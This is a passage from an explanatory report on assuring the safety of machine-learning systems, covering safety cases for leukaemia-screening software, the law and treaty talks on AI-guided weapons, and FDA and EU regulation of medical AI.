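The first stage, scoping, starts by identifying the worst outcome, which is that the software doesn't flag a patient with acute leukaemia and treatment starts late. If a technologist looks at every smear anyway, the software is only an extra check, but if unflagged smears go straight into a report, probably nobody will catch a missed case. The team records which arrangement the laboratory uses, which scanners and stains it has, and how well its staff perform without the software.

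In the second stage of AMLAS, the team turns the goal into measurable safety requirements for performance and robustness. Robustness is how well the model copes with inputs that differ from its training data. The team decides that the software must flag at least 98% of patients in whom 1% of white cells are blasts, and no more than 10% of patients without blasts. It must meet both limits on all the laboratory's scanners and across an agreed range of stain colours.

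These requirements rule out some designs. As calculated earlier, a 200-cell count includes no blasts in 13% of patients with 1% blasts, so even a perfect model could flag only 87% of them. With 500 cells, a model that recognises 80% of individual blasts would flag 98.2% of these patients, if one recognised blast triggers a flag. But any of a healthy patient's 500 cells could then trigger a false flag, so to keep false flags to 10% of healthy patients, the model can mistake only about 1 normal cell in 4,700 for a blast. The team may have to photograph more cells, require two suspicious cells before a flag, or give the technologist more smears to review.

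In the third stage, which deals with data, the team needs smears from its own types of scanner, from adults and children, and from patients with each important kind of leukaemia. It also needs accurate labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-screening study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins and colleagues give a road-sign example in which 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The team therefore has to explain why any gaps in its data are acceptable.

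The team divides the data into three sets, one for training the model, one for checking it during development and one for final verification. Each patient's smears must all go into the same set, or the model could do well in final verification by recognising features of patients it has already seen.

During the fourth stage, learning, developers train several models and choose one. They record why they chose that type of model and where they set its threshold. One model might find more blasts overall while another is better at detecting a rare but urgent leukaemia, so the choice depends partly on which errors do the most harm.

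In the fifth stage, verification, people outside the development team test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. They look for difficult cases as well as typical ones. To show a sensitivity above 98%, they need about 149 patients with blasts if the model misses none, or about 236 if it misses one. Most of these patients should have close to 1% blasts, because a patient with 60% blasts is much easier to detect.

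A system can meet the requirement and still be likely to fail this test. The 500-cell design above has a true sensitivity of 98.2%, which is high enough, but it has only about a 7% chance of flagging all 149 patients. Even a system with 99.5% sensitivity would flag them all only about half the time. The laboratory therefore needs a much larger test or a system considerably better than the requirement.

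In the sixth stage, deployment, the team installs the model and checks that its assumptions still hold. For example, if a scanner runs a compressed version of the model to save computing power, the team has to repeat the tests on that version. Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring the software's performance during use and watching for changes in the laboratory that could make the original requirements unsuitable. If a children's hospital starts sending its samples to the laboratory, the team may need to return to the first stage.

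#### A real case from prostate cancer

Jia and colleagues wrote a safety case for software that reads prostate biopsies in NHS hospitals. Regulators had already approved the product for use in Britain, but they couldn't anticipate how each hospital would use it. The software marks a biopsy image as suspicious or benign. On a suspicious image, it can also fade out the tissue it classifies as harmless. Once the software was in use, the team found a hazard that it hadn't identified at the design stage, according to Paterson and colleagues. The software could correctly report cancer in an image but highlight too little of the cancerous tissue. A pathologist who relied on the highlighting could underestimate the extent of the cancer.

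*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a study of the software at three NHS centres. Pathologists made their own diagnosis, then saw the software's result, and changed the diagnosis or cancer grade for 21 of 386 patients. Five of these changes could have affected treatment. Clare Verrill, who led the study and co-wrote the safety case, said it showed that the NHS could roll out the technology "safely and effectively", according to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026).

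The study is good evidence that the software can prompt useful second looks, but much weaker evidence about rare harms. Pathologists used the software in 1,049 cases. Even if none of those patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1 in 350. Two of the people who wrote the safety case also work for the software's maker.

### Tools that support the argument

#### Formal verification

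Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model has some property for every input in a defined range. It works best when the model has few inputs. Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. Researchers proved that the network's alerts would not contradict one another, which no number of test flights could have shown.

Researchers can prove that a network's label for a particular picture won't change if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Most such proofs aren't useful, because images can vary in too many ways. A paler stain on a tissue slide, for example, changes almost every pixel, often by more than that amount. Such a proof also doesn't show that the original label was right.

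#### Monitors

A monitor checks whether conditions or inputs still resemble those the developers planned for. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car measures the light outside and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. A laboratory could similarly measure the colour of each slide and send unusual ones to be examined under a microscope.

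A monitor can detect only the differences that it measures, so a colour check won't reveal a rare type of leukaemia on a normally stained slide. There must also be a safe fallback when the monitor detects a problem. Laboratory staff can examine the slide under a microscope, but no pilot can take over a drone that has lost its radio link.

#### Backup rules and repeated checks

A simple rule can limit the damage when a model fails. For example, a laboratory might send a technologist every smear from a patient with a very high white-cell count, whatever the software reports. Such a rule helps most when it catches cases the model misses, but the same cases are often hard for both. If a patient has very few blasts (immature blood cells), the software may misread the smear and the white-cell count may be normal, so neither the software nor the rule would flag the case.

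Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with programs that separate teams write for the same task. Using several programs improves reliability, but by much less than it would if they failed independently, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

Repeated checks by one model can also fail together. If a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of video frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames will be right 94% of the time. But a pedestrian in deep shadow is probably in shadow in all five frames, so the detector may make the same error in each and the vote would help less.

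A backup rule can also create a new hazard, as Google's 10-second limit on updating its earthquake estimates did in Türkiye in 2023.

#### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the software runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Breast screening researchers used one to discover that their software needed a new threshold, before it could affect any patient. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the software, because they don't see its output.

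A staged release can show whether a system is safe enough while limiting the harm. The laboratory might first use the software only as a second check, then let staff see its results when they begin reading each smear, and only later allow it to clear smears alone. If a fault affects 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that it will occur at least once in the first 3,000 patients. But that helps only if someone notices it, so staff should still examine a random sample of the smears that the software clears. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* includes advice on updates to the AI software or the scanner, either of which can make earlier safety evidence out of date.

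### Technical standards

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the table shows the highest failure rate allowed at each level and the number of trials without a failure needed to demonstrate that rate.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
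|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard's 2010 edition highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software, but also accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Much of the standard's other advice assumes that engineers write a detailed specification and check the program against it, but a learned model has no such specification for what a blast looks like.

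ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is an attempt to connect functional safety with AI. It considers how directly an AI component affects safety and whether existing standards can cover the technology. Where those standards fall short, it suggests extra measures such as monitors and backup systems. A technical report gives guidance and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't prove a product safe by citing it. The standards bodies then drafted a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide requirements.

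Carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, which Paterson and colleagues list among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the European aviation regulator's first usable guidance covered only machine learning that assists a person. None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate for a blood-cell reader, an earthquake alert or a drone, so someone still has to choose and justify a rate for each.

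### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The problem is worse when the developer writes the safety case, as is usual, because the developer wants to sell the product.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The type had a safety case, but one aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

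Defenders reply that people make such assumptions with or without a safety case, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, making this point. It is a good reply if an independent reader has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the safety case. In the Nimrod case, the people checking the documents didn't challenge them properly.

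Under AMLAS, developers don't see the verification data and testers look for realistic ways to make the model fail, which partly addresses the objection. Reviewers can also search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is true. For the claim that software finds 98% of patients with blasts, one defeater would be that all the test slides came from one hospital. Some researchers are trying to generate defeaters with language models, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). That may produce more objections, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

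There is little evidence about whether safety cases for machine learning prevent accidents. Researchers have applied AMLAS, a method for building these safety cases, to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and emergency braking, but their studies mostly show that the method is usable. It also takes a lot of work, producing 34 separate pieces of evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians. Arguments focused on the AI also don't fully cover how clinicians use it, according to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. A good safety case should therefore include evidence about human review, such as how often reviewers catch deliberately inserted errors.

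### What each sector can realistically collect

| | Evidence people can collect | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Range tests with real vehicles and decoys, plus a record of every launch | Error rates under the tested conditions | New deception, and what happened after the video cut out |
| Earthquake alerts | Thousands of small earthquakes, and recordings of past large ones | How often alerts are false, and typical errors in magnitude | Performance in the next very large earthquake |
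| Storm and flood forecasts | Dozens of storms a year, and tests on past weather | Average errors in track, wind and river level | Unprecedented storms and rivers without gauges |
| Blood-cell images | Thousands of stored slides, with extra cases of known disease | Miss rates of 1 or 2% for common abnormalities | Rare leukaemias, new stains and new scanners |

Medical laboratories can most easily collect strong evidence. They can gather stored slides from many hospitals, deliberately include more patients with leukaemia, and confirm the diagnosis with other tests. Blood-analyser studies so far have often been much smaller, with as few as 17 patients who had blasts.

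Three of Google's 1,279 earthquake alerts were false. If the events were independent, the long-run share of false alerts is probably below about 0.6%. Very large earthquakes are too rare for a similar calculation, so engineers have to test the system on recordings of past ones, preferably including some that they didn't use to revise it.

Each season adds only a few dozen storms on which to test a forecasting model. If a model forecast 41 storms without a disastrous error, it could still make such errors in about 7% of storms. Physical models and human forecasters provide other reasons for confidence, as long as they don't all share the same error.

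Armies could test for one of the most serious risks of weapons guidance fairly cheaply. On the hypothetical road described earlier, the software had to flag no more than 5 of 1,900 civilian vehicles for 95% of its flags to be right. An army could test this by showing the software about 1,140 different civilian vehicles and checking that it flagged none. The result would apply only to similar vehicles, weather and backgrounds, and the army would need to repeat the test after each update. There seem to be no published results from such a test for any weapon now used in Ukraine.

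## What rules govern AI-guided weapons?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to AI-guided weapons as it does to rifles and artillery shells. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and Britain have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts that many of the same rules bind every state by custom. No treaty deals specifically with AI-guided weapons, and none requires an army to show how often its software mistakes a civilian car for a military one.

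### What the law requires of an attacker

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Whether an object is military often depends on how people are using it, but recognition software classifies it by appearance. A minivan becomes a lawful target if soldiers fill it with ammunition, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* gives the example of telling a fighter with a bazooka from a civilian with a broom.

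The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, but it doesn't define how much doubt is enough. Software requires a numerical threshold, so an engineer who sets the recognition threshold at 0.7 decides how much doubt is enough for every later attack that uses that setting, perhaps without a lawyer knowing.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. A label such as "truck" gives no information about either. Destroying an ammunition truck may decide a battle while destroying a truck full of blankets won't, and a strike on either does more harm next to a bus stop than in an empty field. A fixed threshold treats all these cases alike, so a commander has to weigh the harm for a particular place and time before launch.

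Attackers must also do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it isn't. Losing the link doesn't make a drone illegal, but it means that almost all these precautions have to come before the pilot locks on. If engineers can easily program a drone to abandon its attack when it loses the target, an army that leaves this feature out will find it hard to argue that it took every feasible precaution.

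### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state doesn't have to publish its conclusion, and no outside body checks it.

Not every state has this duty. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls reviews a legal obligation for "many states". Türkiye, which hasn't joined the protocol, told other governments in September 2026 that it would review weapons only under its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States reviews its weapons under its own military policy.

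Reviewers of recognition software need to say where the army may use it and against what, rather than simply approve or reject it. On the hypothetical roads described earlier, the same software's flags were nearly always right near the trenches, but half of them were wrong far behind the front. A commander could perhaps use it lawfully only near the trenches.

Updates are a harder problem because each retrained model may make different errors. If every update counts as a new weapon, lawyers and testers have to repeat their work every few weeks, but otherwise an army could end up using a model that no reviewer has examined. Governments haven't settled how to treat updates. At a September 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American and French delegates both listed reviews of modified systems among the questions that need more work,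 according to an automatic transcript.

### American policy

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

It requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before the armed forces start using it.

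These rules give the military a lot of discretion. The directive sets no maximum error rate, the reviewers all work for the Pentagon, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Weapons that only pursue targets chosen by an operator count as "semi-autonomous" and don't need the senior review, provided they have no autonomous mode. In the United States, a module like The Fourth Law's target lock could therefore go into service after ordinary testing and legal review.

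In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* notes that the Pentagon still hadn't released a new version by late September. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

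In April, the Pentagon had already revised its separate guidance on choosing targets, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also from Bloomberg, quotes a new chapter in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions. Both statements could be true, since the chapter is about the future, but the directive doesn't guarantee that a human will always be in the loop for those decisions.

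The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on plans for the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

### British policy

Britain's rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive. It sets out how the people who build, buy and use military AI should apply five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The principles require them to consider the effects on people, make clear who is responsible, ensure that users understand the system, reduce bias and other harms, and show that the system is reliable. In the 2022 policy, the ministry also opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement".

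"Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate", and the ministry judges for itself whether it has met the standard. Britain may also soon loosen its policy. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item, mentions a *Financial Times* report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This is weak evidence, since it is a single second-hand sentence, and it doesn't show that the government has decided anything.

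### The treaty talks up to September 2026

Governments have discussed international rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is and says that its users need control and human judgement to obey the law. It also has sections on accountability and reducing risks.

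Some states were unhappy with the final text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to a *Washington Post* investigation relayed by IANS, the United States and Russia spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the document. They removed requirements that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack and that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". The final report also left out traceability, which would help investigators learn how a system reached a targeting decision.

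The newspaper relied on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks, and neither government answered its questions. But Austria's public complaint supports the newspaper's general account. The American position is also consistent with US policy, because Directive 3000.09 has never required a person to check every target.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules. On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which forced the members into informal sessions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was stalling on purpose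 while the American delegation looked for a compromise, according to RBC-Ukraine.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, a phrase that Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* takes from *The Guardian*. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the instrument will cover how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

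A United Nations document shows that governments had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The difference now is that the group has to produce an instrument instead of measures or elements, though it still can't do so if one member objects.

### The arguments for and against a treaty

Russia argues that existing law fully covers these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States says the experts need more time on technical and legal questions and proposed a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reports. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists Israel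 as another opponent of the proposed treaty talks.

Austria argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also said more discussion wouldn't settle the remaining disagreements, since a decade of it hadn't. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

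The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries most about unpredictability. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, and so can't properly judge the harm to civilians. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants similar rules and would also ban any weapon that people can't meaningfully control.

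France and several other countries fall between the supporters and opponents of binding law. Antena 3 lists France, Britain and Germany among the states that resisted it, but the French delegate had said in September that France could accept negotiations. HeadTopics describes a French plan to combine binding and non-binding rules.

Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, and 163 states backed a United Nations resolution in October calling for negotiations, according to Anews. Those states could negotiate outside the conference, as others did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already urged states to use the UN General Assembly's autumn session to show they were ready to begin negotiating.

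The most important armies might stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the convention. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used those weapons in the current war. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them outside the convention. A treaty without the major powers might still influence manufacturers and smaller armies, but it wouldn't bind the countries that use most AI-guided drones today.

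#### Can precise guidance spare civilians?

Russia also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. The United States pointed to their precision at an earlier conference in 2021, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*.

This argument has some merit. CSIS reports hit rates of roughly 15% without AI guidance and 75% with it. At those rates, every three hits would come with about 17 misses without AI guidance, but only about one with it. Many of the misses would land in empty fields, but near a village, fewer misses could save lives.

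However, this is an argument for helping a drone reach a target that a person chose, not for letting software choose the target. If half the vehicles the software flags are civilian, better aim only makes the drone more likely to destroy them. Software might someday identify targets better than a tired or frightened soldier, but supporters of autonomous weapons would need to show this with measured error rates, which armies don't publish.

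### When a person chose the target

A ban on weapons that select their own targets might exclude most of the AI-guided drones now in use. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), a draft by the experts' group, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. When a drone only follows a truck that its pilot has marked, the pilot has selected the target.

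Before the experts adopted their report, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he understood the final definition, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. He distinguished between a group of targets that the attackers have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. In his view, a weapon that makes that decision is autonomous, and the classification depends on what the weapon can do rather than what its makers designed it for.

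The table applies this reading to the kinds of drone described earlier.

| How the drone attacks | Would it count as autonomous? |
|---|---|
| The pilot marks a truck, and the drone can only follow what the pilot marks | Probably not |
| The pilot marks a truck, but the drone can also search for targets by itself | Possibly, because its abilities count even when the pilot doesn't use them |
| The crew picks out one convoy, and the drone hits a vehicle in it | Probably not |
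| The crew sends the drone to a map square, and it attacks military equipment it recognises there | Yes, unless a person approves the object first |
| The crew loads a picture of a warehouse, and the drone attacks the first match | Yes |

Sending a drone to a map square would therefore not count as choosing the target. Some of Ukraine's medium-range drones would then count as autonomous weapons if no operator approves the final target. But the chair's reading doesn't bind governments. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the text as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. A government could try to describe a map square as such a limit.

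Even a weapon that counts as autonomous wouldn't automatically be illegal. According to IANS, the text restricts systems that can't operate within the law of armed conflict.

There are good reasons to leave simple trackers out of a ban, since heat-seeking missiles also finish attacks by themselves and a person has at least looked at the tracker's original target. But a tracker can switch from an army truck to the bus behind it, and then the drone hits a target nobody chose. The ordinary duties of distinction and precaution still apply to that attack, as does the weapons review, but rules written only for autonomous weapons might not.

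### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

Software can't be held responsible for what a weapon does. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes a sentence in the experts' draft saying that responsibility cannot pass to machines. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. If they break the law, the state owes compensation, but victims often have no court that can make it pay.

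Punishing a person is harder, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A pilot who locks on to an army truck and watches the drone swerve into a bus hasn't deliberately attacked civilians. Commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a program's misreading of an image isn't a crime. So many people can also share responsibility that no single person seems to be at fault, as happened after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

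The case is stronger against a commander who keeps launching the drones after learning that they attack buses. It is also stronger against one who sends an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, as someone did in Zaporizhzhia, because that decision came before the software did anything. Armies therefore have an incentive not to measure how often the software picks civilian vehicles, since without that measurement it is harder to prove that a commander knew.

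Suing the manufacturer may not work either. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), partly because American law bars suits over combat in wartime. The government later paid the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

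All of these routes depend on finding out what happened, so the removal of traceability from the Geneva text matters. Without records, investigators may be unable to tell a pilot's mistake from a software error. But an army could record, before each launch, who chose the target or search area, which version of the software was on board and what its threshold was.

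## Who approves and monitors AI in medicine and public warning?

Armies review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. Companies that make medical software usually need approval from an outside body before they can sell it. The law normally gives a government agency the job of issuing official public warnings, but in many countries a technology company can also send its own alerts to millions of phones without anyone approving its software first.

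### Three routes to the American market

Most AI devices reach American hospitals through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The manufacturer submits test results but doesn't normally have to run a new clinical trial.

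A new type of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so its manufacturer can use the De Novo route. The FDA judges the device on evidence about the device itself and creates a category for it, and later devices can use that device as their predicate. IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician, took this route in 2018. In 2020 the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, by comparison with IDx-DR. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

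The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 (96%) went through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,230 devices and haematology, which includes blood-cell readers, for only 22. The true total is probably higher. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list isn't comprehensive.

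Comparing each device with an earlier one can let standards slip. If the studies are too small to detect a 2-point drop in sensitivity, five generations of a device, each compared with the one before, could each lose 2 points and still pass, taking sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence for one device can carry over to its successors. The FDA can reduce this risk by also asking for a comparison with human experts, as it did for the AI100 blood-cell scanner.

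### The operator's responsibility for each cell

US regulations classify a blood-cell reader as an "automated cell-locating device" (21 CFR 864.5260). The AI100's predicate, the already marketed device it was compared with for FDA clearance, was CellaVision's DC-1. In the FDA summary's description of the AI100's intended use, a skilled operator "identifies and classifies each cell according to type". But in a table in the same summary, the operator confirms or changes the machine's pre-classification.

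Operators are more open to automation bias when they confirm a label than when they classify a cell from scratch, and they cannot correct the label of a cell that the scanner never photographed. The stated intended use still makes them responsible for the final answer.

Because this wording leaves the final decision to a person, the manufacturer can test the software and its user together, and doesn't have to show that the software could safely report results alone. To sell a version that did, it would need a new intended use, and the DC-1 would probably no longer be a suitable predicate.

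### Approving later changes in advance

Developers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan still needs one. IntuitionLabs dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to August 2025.

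A company that sells blood-cell software might plan to retrain its model for a new scanner. The plan should state how many slides the company will test, which hospitals will supply them and what share of blasts the new version must detect. If the new version passes, laboratories can have it within weeks.

Repeated attempts can make a strict test less reliable. If the test wrongly passes an inadequate version 5% of the time and the company tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the results are independent. If the company reuses the same slides, its developers also gradually learn which changes improve the score on those slides. A good plan should therefore require fresh slides and a record of every failed attempt.

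### How much evidence is public?

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices, but many summaries leave out basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found a sample size for only 323 (47%). The median sample size was 300, and a device that made no errors in 300 cases could still plausibly have an error rate of about 1%. Only six summaries described a randomised trial.

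*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that about half of devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them. Another quarter had no such study, according to their published summaries. Most of the studies used existing records or images instead of following new patients. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but hospitals can't use unpublished evidence to choose between products.

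Evidence that a device improves patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which might not include trials that began after clearance. The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes" is therefore too strong, though a few missed trials wouldn't change the finding that such evidence is rare.

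### What recalls can and can't reveal

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a device that breaks the rules or could harm someone. For software, this may just mean installing an update. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

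| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but the lack of a study may not be the reason. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, devices without a reported study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

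*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), examined 950 devices. About 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. The early recalls suggest that better testing before release could have found some of the faults.

Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the most common reported problems involved how people used the device, followed by software problems. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem report in either of the two safety databases searched, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Some reports may have used a different product name, and companies may have found other faults themselves.

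### Europe's two layers of rules

In the European Union, most medical AI needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. These bodies apply one regulation to medical devices in general and another to laboratory tests, including blood-cell readers.

The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. This covers most medical AI, though not some simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Companies will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, design the product so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Device law already has some similar requirements, such as risk management,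 but the AI Act is more specific about data and human oversight.

Lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

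The date for medical devices is therefore normally 2 August 2028, but IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some may also fall into the second group, which has an earlier date. Software that sorts emergency patients could be one example, so its manufacturer should check which date applies.

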